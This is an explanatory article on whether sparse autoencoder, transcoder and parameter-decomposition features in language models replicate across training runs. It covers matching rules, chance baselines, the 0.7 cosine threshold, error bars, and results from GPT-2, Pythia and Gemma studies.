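# When does an interpretability decomposition replicate? Agreement across training seeds and dataset sizes

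## What does it mean to run a decomposition again?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Much of it starts by splitting a network's activations or weights into a set of parts, called a decomposition, that researchers can name, test and edit one at a time. Common methods start from random numbers, and training the same method twice on the same network often gives different parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, relate this to many researchers' goal of listing every feature inside a model and then checking the list for safety properties. That goal depends on there being one correct list. Running the method again with different random numbers directly tests this, though "again" needs a more precise definition.

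### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Its layers read from this list and add their results back into it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they call any such list of intermediate numbers an activation vector. The residual stream holds 768 numbers per token in GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a sublayer that passes each token's list through simple units called neurons.

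Polysemanticity makes neurons hard to study, even though they look like the natural parts to choose. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes it as the tendency of neurons to activate on many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several of them.

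The case against neurons is weaker than it looked a few years ago. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 4B to test how easy it is to distinguish the examples that activate a unit. Neurons scored about as well as learned features on the inputs that activate them most strongly, but noticeably worse on inputs from their whole range of activity. Many learned features were also near copies of single neurons, and these reappear across training runs far more often than the rest.

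A sparse autoencoder (SAE) sets the neurons aside and looks for directions, meaning fixed patterns across all 768 numbers. It is a small network that takes in one activation vector $x$ and has to rebuild it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the computation has two steps:

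$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The upper line is the encoder. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$. Its dot product with $x$, adjusted by the two bias terms, measures how strongly $x$ points in that direction, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. The result, $z$, is the sparse code, which has one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. The lower line is the decoder, which scales column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ (the decoder direction of feature $i$) by $z_i$ and adds up the results. A feature here is one learned unit with its two directions, and calling it a feature does not imply that the network "really" uses it. The full set of features is the dictionary, and the number of features is its width.

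Training adjusts the SAE's weights, with the studied network frozen, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the entries of $z$ and pushes most of them to zero; the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. As Gao and colleagues point out, the penalty also shrinks the activations that ought to stay large. Their preferred alternative, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest entries and needs no penalty at all:

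$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

The researcher then picks the number of active features directly and does not have to search for a $\lambda$ that produces it.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with 46,080 features each, 60 for every number in the residual stream. They used about 410 million tokens of training text (400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens). One of these SAEs, at a middle layer, used about 69 features on an average token. Only about 26,000 of its features fired at all over 500,000 tokens, and Braun and colleagues count the rest as dead. Gao and colleagues trained a much larger dictionary, with 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

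A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. In Dunefsky and colleagues' version, the reconstruction term is the squared distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. Each feature's encoder direction is therefore in the MLP's input space, and its decoder direction is in the MLP's output space. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates one MLP, from cross-layer transcoders, which learn jointly to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs.

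Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) approximates each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$, where each piece is the outer product of two vectors. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights while minimizing how many matter on any one input. To check that a piece does not matter, the method deletes a random share of it and compares the network's output with the original output. That paper used only toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor, which searches for the most damaging deletions, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

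### Why comparing weights entry by entry fails

Two SAE runs could learn exactly the same features and still have weight matrices that look nothing alike, because features have no fixed order. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a shuffled SAE. Permuting the rows of the encoder, and the columns of the decoder to match, changes the weights but not the function. Feature 12 in one run may therefore be feature 30,411 in the next. Researchers have to pair up the features before scoring them, and they use several pairing rules.

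Scale can move as well. In a ReLU SAE, multiply the encoder row and encoder bias of feature $i$ by a positive number $s$, and divide its decoder column $d_i$ by $s$. The activation grows by the factor that the direction loses, and the feature's contribution to the reconstruction does not change:

$$(s\,z_i)\left(\frac{d_i}{s}\right) = z_i\,d_i$$

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) notes that this freedom would also defeat the L1 penalty, since a tiny $s$ makes the penalty arbitrarily small without reducing accuracy. One common fix is to reset every decoder column to length one during training. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, does this after every minibatch, even though its SAEs use TopK. The other fix leaves the lengths free and multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column, so that $s$ cancels.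 Either way, researchers mostly compare directions by cosine similarity, which ignores length.

TopK allows less rescaling. Scaling a single feature changes which $k$ activations are the largest, so the function is preserved only if all features are scaled by the same factor. In parameter decomposition, multiplying one vector in a piece $U_c V_c^\top$ by any nonzero factor and dividing the other by it leaves the piece unchanged, so it makes sense to compare the products rather than the individual vectors.

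Sign causes less trouble than order or scale, but whether a comparison should ignore it depends on the architecture. Activations in an ordinary ReLU SAE cannot be negative, so a direction and its opposite are separate features and a comparison should keep them apart. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a variant that permits negative activations. Flipping the signs of a direction and its activation together changes nothing in that variant, so the paper's definition of agreement treats two dictionaries as equal if they differ only in order and sign.

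### What can change between two runs

A run is one complete training of a decomposition, with its own seed, data and settings. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, and the code determines which choices those are. A researcher might also change other things between runs, such as the data or settings.

| What changes | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Does training reach the same features from another starting point? |
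| Data order | Does the sequence in which activations arrive steer the result? |
| Data sample | Do the features depend on the particular texts in the sample? |
| Token budget | Do features from a small amount of data persist with more? |
| Optimisation steps | Had the run settled, or would further training still move the features? |
| Width | Do features stay whole when the dictionary has room for more? |
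| Sparsity ($\lambda$ or $k$) | Do the features depend on how many may fire at once? |
| Seed of the studied network | Does another network, trained the same way, contain similar features? |

Varying one row at a time is harder than the table suggests. More tokens usually mean more optimisation steps, unless the run repeats its data or changes its batch size. Width also affects how much training a dictionary needs. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge on GPT-2 small grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6, so a dictionary eight times as wide needs about three and a half times the tokens. If a researcher compares the two widths at the same token budget, the wider dictionary will be further from convergence.

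Changing the seed of the studied network differs from the other tests, which hold the network fixed and test the decomposition method. Retraining tests whether the network itself learns the same features. If a second language model lacks some feature of the first, an SAE may have described both correctly. *PhysSAE* (2026) varies both kinds of seed. It trains physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations, from several seeds, and then trains three SAEs on each network, again from different seeds. In such a study, "the result held across seeds" could refer to the seeds of the networks or those of the SAEs.

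Even when the network is fixed, "another seed" can mean different things. In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose changed only the SAE's initial weights and kept the data and its order the same. Braun and colleagues' two seeds changed both the initial weights and the text samples used for training and evaluation. Agreement is more impressive under their design because the features had to persist through both changes, but disagreement is harder to interpret. One of their three SAE types, trained only to preserve the network's final output, gave quite different features under the second seed, and the cause could be the new weights, the new text, or both. The other two types gave similar features despite both changes, so the training objective clearly matters a lot.

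Balagansky and colleagues matched features between SAEs on adjacent layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and got positive results. Paulo and Belrose later learned, in personal communication with DeepMind's interpretability team, that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. They think the positive results probably depend on this, but did not measure how much.

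A shared seed could inflate agreement between runs. If two SAEs of the same shape start from the same random weights, feature 12 begins with the same direction in both. Any feature that barely changes during training will then match its counterpart at the end, whatever the activations contain. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features without a matching neuron stay relatively close to their random starting weights, so such features may be common. A published agreement score therefore means little unless we know whether the runs had separate initial weights.

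### What could come back

Once we know what changed, we still have to decide what counts as the same result. At least five things could recur: the directions, the firing patterns, the subspace the directions span, the effect of an intervention, and the scientific conclusion.

Most studies compare directions, and an SAE feature has two, an encoder direction and a decoder direction. Brzozowski and Chung observe that researchers in practice use the encoder direction to detect a concept and the decoder direction to steer the model, which means changing its activations to change its output. One direction could replicate when the other does not. Researchers who want a detector would then report a different outcome from those who want a steering vector, even with the same pair of runs.

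A feature's firing pattern is the set of inputs on which it activates, and how strongly. Nelson and colleagues prove that the dictionary's directions do not always determine this pattern. For some dictionaries, given any encoder that reconstructs the data to a certain accuracy, there is another, equally accurate encoder that activates different features on some inputs. This is possible because a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions may allow more than one way to build the same vector from a few of them. Their definition of a repeatable SAE therefore requires both the dictionary and the codes to agree across runs. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, so how often trained SAEs behave this way has to be measured.

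Two runs can find the same subspace but different directions within it. For example, one run may settle on two directions in a plane, and another run on two different directions in the same plane. A feature-by-feature comparison would show a mismatch even though both runs found the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in GPT-2, where the features that rarely reappear across runs concentrate in lower-dimensional subspaces that are reproducible.

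In an intervention, researchers delete or amplify a feature and measure how the model's behavior changes. Features from two runs may have different effects even if their directions closely match, because deleting a feature removes its direction multiplied by its activation, and the activation may differ between runs. Two dissimilar features can also shift the model's output in much the same way.

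The scientific conclusion is the loosest of the five and often the one readers care about. In *PhysSAE*, SAEs trained on the same network agreed poorly, with a mean cosine of about 0.35 after the best one-to-one pairing, but the measure of causal localisation was stable across networks trained from different seeds. *PhysSAE* infers that localisation belongs to the network's representation and not to any particular SAE. However, the conclusion held across network seeds, while the directions varied across SAE seeds. Showing that the conclusion does not depend on the choice of SAE would require repeating the localisation measurement with several SAEs on the same network.

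## How are two runs matched and scored?

Scores that compare feature directions all start from a table of cosines. For every decoder direction $a_i$ in run A and every decoder direction $b_j$ in run B, the table holds

$$S_{ij} = \frac{a_i \cdot b_j}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

Two dictionaries of 16,384 features give about 268 million entries. The scores differ in how they reduce the table to one number, and they can disagree even when each run has only three features:

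| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

### Nearest neighbour or one to one

The simplest rule gives each feature its nearest neighbour in the other run. The mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) averages the cosines to those neighbours over all $F$ features of a run:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \max_j S_{ij}$$

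The largest entries in the three rows are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30, so the MMCS from A to B is 0.68. The largest entries in the columns are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30, so the MMCS from B to A is 0.62. Some papers average the two directions to get a single figure. Brzozowski and Chung expand MMCS as "mean min cosine similarity", but they describe this nearest-neighbour average.

The two results differ because A1 and A2 both have B1 as their nearest neighbour. Paulo and Belrose regard this as the weakness of the MMCS: many features in one run can take credit for the same feature in the other. One-to-one matching rules that out. It looks for the reordering $\sigma$ of run B that makes the average cosine as large as possible:

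$$\frac{1}{F}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{F} S_{i\,\sigma(i)}$$

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best reordering without trying every one. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a mean of 0.62. The one-to-one mean cannot exceed the MMCS in either direction, because no assigned partner is closer than the nearest neighbour.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a version of this mean as a standard score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

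$$\mathrm{PW\text{-}MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \left|S_{i\,\sigma(i)}\right|$$

With more than two runs, the score is the average PW-MCC over all pairs. The only change is the absolute value, which comes from independent component analysis, where the sign of a component is arbitrary. In an ordinary ReLU SAE the sign matters because opposite directions fire on different inputs, but PW-MCC would still score them as a perfect match.

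The running time of one-to-one matching grows with the cube of the dictionary width. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and Belrose's experiments, reported in a blog post that matching two dictionaries of 131,000 features took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory. A nearest-neighbour search needs less memory because it can process the similarity table in parts. Gerasimov and colleagues chose it partly for this reason and partly because it scores each feature separately.

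The choice of rule matters much less in practice than in the example. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of features that found a match under each rule, and the overlap was 0.978 (features in both sets divided by features in either). Paulo and Belrose also found that switching rules barely changed the share of matched features. As expected, the features that did better under the nearest-neighbour rule were those whose neighbour was already matched to a different feature. However, both checks used dictionaries of equal width. If one dictionary is much wider, several of its features may be specialised versions of one feature in the other, and the two rules should then disagree more.

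We can compare decoder directions between the two runs because both describe the same activation space. Different layers have different spaces, so Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, match features across layers by the contexts in which they fire most strongly, and measure how much work it takes to turn one weighted set of contexts into the other. They also prove that errors in the scores cannot change a nearest-neighbour match if the best candidate leads the second best by more than twice the error. The same condition applies to cosines. A2 has a cosine of 0.80 with B1 and 0.60 with B2, so errors below 0.10 could not change its match.

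### Counting matches

A mean cosine of 0.6 could arise because every feature has a mediocre counterpart, or because just over half have a perfect one and the rest have none. Many papers therefore count the features whose cosine reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. In the example, two thirds of run A's features reach it under nearest-neighbour matching and one third under one-to-one matching.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter count. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, and accept a pair only if both matchings contain it and both cosines reach the threshold:

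$$\text{strict share} = \frac{1}{F}\,\#\left\{i : \sigma_{dec}(i)=\sigma_{enc}(i)=j,\;\; S^{dec}_{ij}\ge 0.7,\;\; S^{enc}_{ij}\ge 0.7\right\}$$

If the encoder directions of A1 and B1 had a cosine of only 0.65, the strict share in the example would be zero, even though their decoder directions are nearly identical.

Papers that appear to use the same protocol may count matches differently. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-feature SAE from five seeds and found that 93.3% of features, or 14 out of 15, matched on average. It contrasts this with the roughly 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for large SAEs. But it describes a single matching with a cosine above 0.7, which is a looser test than the strict match. The difference in width is probably the main reason for the gap, but the counting rule may contribute. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders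 with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the MMCS averaged over both directions, the nearest-neighbour share above 0.7, and the strict share.

The share of features that match also depends on whether dead features are counted. Only about 56% of the features in Braun and colleagues' GPT-2 SAE were alive. If dead features stay near their random starting directions and match nothing, the share over the whole dictionary could not exceed 56%, even if every live feature had a match. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides by all features unless it marks a figure as live-only. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a feature as alive if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1, regardless of whether it fires.

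### A probability for each feature

The share for one pair of runs gives no indication of whether the same features would match in a third run. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate this feature by feature. They train $N+1$ SAEs that differ only in their initial weights, choose one as the anchor, and count how many of the other $N$ contain a close counterpart of each anchor feature:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j S^{(k)}_{ij} \ge 0.7\right]$$

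Here $S^{(k)}$ is the table of cosines between the anchor and run $k$, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result estimates the feature's reappearance probability. Averaging this estimate over all anchor features gives the nearest-neighbour share averaged over the $N$ comparisons, so the estimates provide both the pairwise score and a value for each feature.

Their main experiment has 96 SAEs and therefore 95 comparisons. They call a feature unstable if its estimate is at most 5% (it recurs in at most 4 of the 95 runs) and stable if its estimate is at least 95% (it recurs in at least 91).

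Few groups have the compute for 96 runs, and the estimate quickly becomes coarse with fewer. Five seeds give four comparisons, so $\hat p_i$ can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A feature with a true probability of 0.8 will still recur in all four runs 41% of the time and look perfectly stable. A feature that recurs in none of the four could have a true probability as high as 0.60, by the usual 95% binomial interval, compared with 0.04 for a feature that recurs in none of 95.

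*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* compares against only two other seeds in its main experiments and four in a follow-up check. It labels a feature stable if it matches in all of them and unstable if it matches in none, and leaves the rest unlabelled. With two comparisons, a feature that reappears half the time has a one in four chance of being labelled stable and the same chance of being labelled unstable. These errors matter less for a trend across thousands of features than for a claim about one feature.

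### The chance baseline

Two unrelated dictionaries still have an MMCS above zero, because each feature's nearest neighbour is the best of thousands of candidates. The size of this effect is easy to estimate if all directions are random. The cosine between two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, and for large $d$ it is close to normally distributed. The largest of $F$ draws from a standard normal distribution is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln F}$, which gives

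$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j S_{ij}\right] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

For 16,384 features in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.16, which is slightly too high. Including the next terms of the approximation lowers it to about 0.14. Liu derives this baseline in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* from the order statistics of the cosines (the distribution of the largest of many draws) and reports predictions within 0.03% of measured baselines for dimensions from 128 to 1,024.

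The baseline rises slowly with width. Making the dictionary eight times wider raises the formula's result from 0.16 to 0.18. Reducing the dimension has a far larger effect. The same 16,384 features in 128 dimensions would give 0.39.

A raw score therefore means different things in different models. Liu reports an MMCS of 0.73 for SAEs on a small transformer with 128 dimensions, which is 2.44 times the random value, so the baseline is near 0.30. Ratios to the baseline are also hard to compare across models, because a perfect score would be about 3.3 times random in Liu's transformer but about 7 times random in the GPT-2 example. The rescaled score $(\text{score}-\text{baseline})/(1-\text{baseline})$ is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement in both models. Liu's 0.73 becomes 0.61 on that scale.

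Chance affects scores most in toy experiments. Song and colleagues tested their score on artificial data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true dictionary, and standard SAEs scored 0.63. In eight dimensions, the best absolute cosine between a random direction and 16 random candidates is typically about 0.68. One-to-one matching lowers that figure somewhat, but the standard SAEs may still have done little better than chance.

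Each score also needs its own baseline, as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* argues. One-to-one matching has a lower baseline than the MMCS, and taking absolute values raises the baseline. For the share of features matched at a cosine threshold of 0.7, the baseline in 768 dimensions is practically zero, because 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from the mean cosine between random directions.

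The baseline should repeat every step that could have raised the real score. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports a mean decoder cosine of 0.724 between matched features, against 0.034 for a random baseline. But the real procedure selects its candidates by decoder similarity, while the baseline draws them at random. A baseline that also searched for the most similar decoder directions would score higher, so part of the gap comes from the search.

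Random directions are a lenient baseline because real activations are not evenly spread. If they mostly varied within 100 of the 768 dimensions, and both dictionaries stayed within those dimensions, chance would produce an MMCS of about 0.4. A stricter test is to train two SAEs from different seeds on random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, then score the pair in the usual way. Any agreement beyond that level between SAEs trained on the real activations has to come from structure that the covariance does not capture.

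Gerasimov and colleagues ran a related control by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed in the random network over a wide range of thresholds, while the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group. Automatic explanation scores did not reliably reflect this difference, because features from the random network could still score highly on how well a written explanation predicted their firing. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, recommend routine randomised baselines for the same reason.

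The training procedure can also produce agreement, and a comparison with random directions will not reveal this. Liu found that resampling dead features (restarting them during training) raised the MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, before it fell below that of runs without resampling. The rise may have occurred because resampling often points dead features at badly reconstructed inputs, which could give two runs on the same data nearly the same new directions. Shared initial weights can also inflate the score. Brzozowski and Chung think these shared weights explain the reported stability of archetypal SAEs, a variant that builds its directions from the data.

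### What the 0.7 threshold rests on

A cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard for calling two features the same. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Matching at this threshold is also not transitive, since a feature can match one feature in a second run and another in a third while those two are at right angles to each other.

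EleutherAI chose a threshold of 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the features for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagree. This is good evidence that pairs above 0.7 are rarely accidental, but we can infer much less from it about pairs below 0.7, and the strict match already rejects any pair on which the two matchings disagree. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the pairs on which the matchings agree have an average cosine of 0.72, so many of them must fall below the threshold. Some of those may be real counterparts that the two runs learned imprecisely.

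Gerasimov and colleagues took their 0.7 threshold from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which used it for a different purpose, to identify which features of a larger SAE duplicated features of a smaller one. That paper inserted single features into the smaller SAE, examined how the reconstruction error changed with cosine similarity, and chose thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for the Gemma Scope SAEs. This suggests that the right threshold depends on the model, and that using 0.7 everywhere could make some models look less reproducible than they are.

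There is some evidence that matched features with higher cosines are closer in meaning. Song and colleagues generated a written explanation for every feature in two runs and asked a language model to rate the similarity of matched explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. This supports a cutoff somewhere in the upper range, but not 0.7 specifically, because the top group spans 0.58 to 1 and each average is based on 20 sampled pairs.

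In Paulo and Belrose, the cosine similarities between matched features form two clusters, one high and one low, so moderate changes to a threshold between them should affect relatively few features. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several SAE types and found that raising it always lowered the share of features counted as stable but did not change the ranking of the types. Comparing results at a common threshold is therefore safer than reporting only the percentage of features that replicate.

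The simplest remedy is to plot the share of matched features at every threshold. The area under that curve between 0 and 1 equals the MMCS if no nearest-neighbour cosine is negative. In the three-feature example, all of run A's features match at thresholds up to 0.30, two thirds match up to 0.80 and one third up to 0.95, so the area is 0.68.

### How certain is a score?

Paulo and Belrose's nine runs give $9 \times 8 / 2 = 36$ pairs. The pairs are not independent because each run appears in eight of them, so one badly trained run would lower eight scores.

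The size of the problem depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the scores of two pairs that share a run. For $n$ runs and $m = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, the mean score is as precise as the mean of

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + 2(n-2)\rho}$$

independent pairs. The correlation can be anything from 0 to 0.5. With nine runs, the 36 pairs are therefore worth somewhere between 4.5 and 36 independent ones, and an error bar that ignores the overlap could be almost three times too short.

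A jackknife over runs gives a more honest interval. It leaves out one run at a time, together with all its pairs, and recomputes the mean. If $\bar s_{(r)}$ is the mean without run $r$ and $\bar s$ is the mean of those $n$ values, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\left(\bar s_{(r)} - \bar s\right)^2}$$

If three runs give pairwise scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.66, treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.042, while the jackknife gives 0.083. The half-width of an approximate 95% interval is the standard error times the value from a $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. That value is 4.3 for three runs, so these scores barely constrain the mean. Bootstrapping also works if it resamples whole runs and drops any pair made up of a run and its own copy, which would always score 1.

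Having thousands of features in a dictionary does not make up for having few comparison runs, because the features are not independent. They are trained together, each adjusting to what the others already explain, and all are compared against the same runs. An error bar calculated across features measures how much the features vary, not how much the result would change with a new seed.

Song and colleagues say that, in their experience, two or three runs give a stable estimate of the mean PW-MCC. That is plausible when pairs of runs barely differ. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, for instance, the mean decoder cosine varied by only 0.003 across three pairs of seeds. But two runs form only one pair, which can't show the spread, so at least three runs are needed to check whether pairs barely differ.

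## How much comes back when only the seed changes?

Three studies that trained SAEs differing only in their initial weights seem to disagree. Paulo and Belrose found that fewer than half of the features recurred and concluded that SAEs do not uncover a universal set of features. Song and colleagues measured an average cosine above 0.8 between matched features and concluded that high consistency is achievable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features recur while a small group almost never does. All three got these results with TopK SAEs, so the type of SAE cannot explain the difference.

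### The main results

Paulo and Belrose's main experiment used Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Their SAEs had 32,768 features and learned to reconstruct the output of the model's sixth MLP over the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. Between two runs, 42% of the features were strict matches. The share was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Meta's Llama 3 8B.

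Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, for nine in total, and found that about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would be unmatched. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added runs, and a power law that levels off above zero fit the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. At 35% per run, the nine dictionaries together contain more than 100,000 features that appear in only one of them.

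Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 SAEs show a similar split. Each had 16,384 features, with $k = 64$, and was trained on one billion tokens of residual-stream activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, always in the same order. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few features were near it. About 52% were stable and about 10% unstable, by the 95% and 5% cutoffs. The overall average implies that the remaining 38% recurred in roughly 60% of runs on average.

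Both groups have also published different numbers for what looks like the same experiment. EleutherAI's blog post on the Pythia SAEs reports 53% strict matches, while the January 2025 and 2026 conference versions of the paper both report 42%. The share of features unique to one run fell to 35% with three runs in the blog post, but only with nine in the paper. Gerasimov and colleagues give 52% stable features for their main setting in one table and 45% in another. None of these sources explains the differences. Since numbers from the same group can differ by 7 to 11 points, a gap of that size between two groups may not mean much.

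Song and colleagues scored their runs with PW-MCC, their one-to-one average cosine. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia 160M, using 500 million tokens. TopK with $k = 20$ scored 0.82 across three seeds. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features, TopK with $k = 80$ scored 0.79 across two seeds. For each type of SAE, they tried several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so these are best cases. On Pythia, $k = 20$ was the smallest value they tried, so an even sparser SAE might have scored higher.

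### What the unmatched features look like

Rare features recur less often. Song and colleagues grouped matched pairs by how often both features fire. Pairs that fire about once per million tokens had a mean cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the few that fire more than 26,700 times per million. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%.

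Frequency is still a poor predictor of whether any single feature will replicate. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features had matches in all eight other runs and the rarest had none, but many unmatched features fired more often than fully matched ones. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that in a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature from Pythia 70M, the stable one fired more often only about 61% of the time.

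Many unmatched features are also easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then use it to predict which inputs activate the feature. The average accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, which scored 0.865. The feature it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague explanation about characters inside longer words. Anyone who treated the second run's dictionary as a full list of the model's features would have missed the citation feature.

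The explanations' content is more informative than their scores, which are weak evidence because features from a random network can also score well. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of explanations for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy on a test set of 100. Deleting unstable features also worsened the reconstruction only slightly. One run may therefore miss mostly narrow spelling patterns, at least in GPT-2.

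### Width, sparsity and layer

Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between runs falls as the dictionary gets wider. The strict threshold is only part of the reason. According to EleutherAI's blog post, at 131,000 features, matching by encoder and matching by decoder give different partners for more than 30% of features, regardless of cosine similarity. The 15-feature SAE in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* had a mean matched cosine similarity of 0.89, though it worked on whole sentences rather than tokens.

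Gerasimov and colleagues' results on width are less clear. They trained dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features at three layers in each of three models. The stable share fell from the narrowest dictionary to the widest in seven of the nine cases and rose in the other two. At layer 4 of Pythia 160M, it rose from 42% to 63%. At layer 7, it fell from 57% to 32% between 32,768 and 65,536 features, while the unstable share rose from 10% to 47%. Such an abrupt change looks more like a training problem than a general effect of width. Every dictionary was also trained on one billion tokens, which favours the narrower ones because they converge sooner.

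The effect of $k$ is more consistent. Both groups found that agreement falls as more features can fire at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same for Pythia 70M, where it counted the features that recurred in both of two other runs:

| $k$ | Features that fire regularly | Features that recur in both other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
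| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Only about 16% of the live features recurred at $k = 256$, so dead features do not fully explain the collapse. Pythia 70M has 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active features is hardly sparse, and there may be many equally good ways to build each activation vector.

However, a smaller $k$ is not always better. Song and colleagues tried six values from 20 to 640 on Gemma 2 2B, and agreement peaked at 80. They saw a similar peak in artificial data that combined exactly eight true directions at a time. Recovery of the true dictionary was best at $k = 8$ and fell more steeply below 8 than above it. The best $k$ for a real model probably depends on how many features the model uses at once, which nobody knows in advance.

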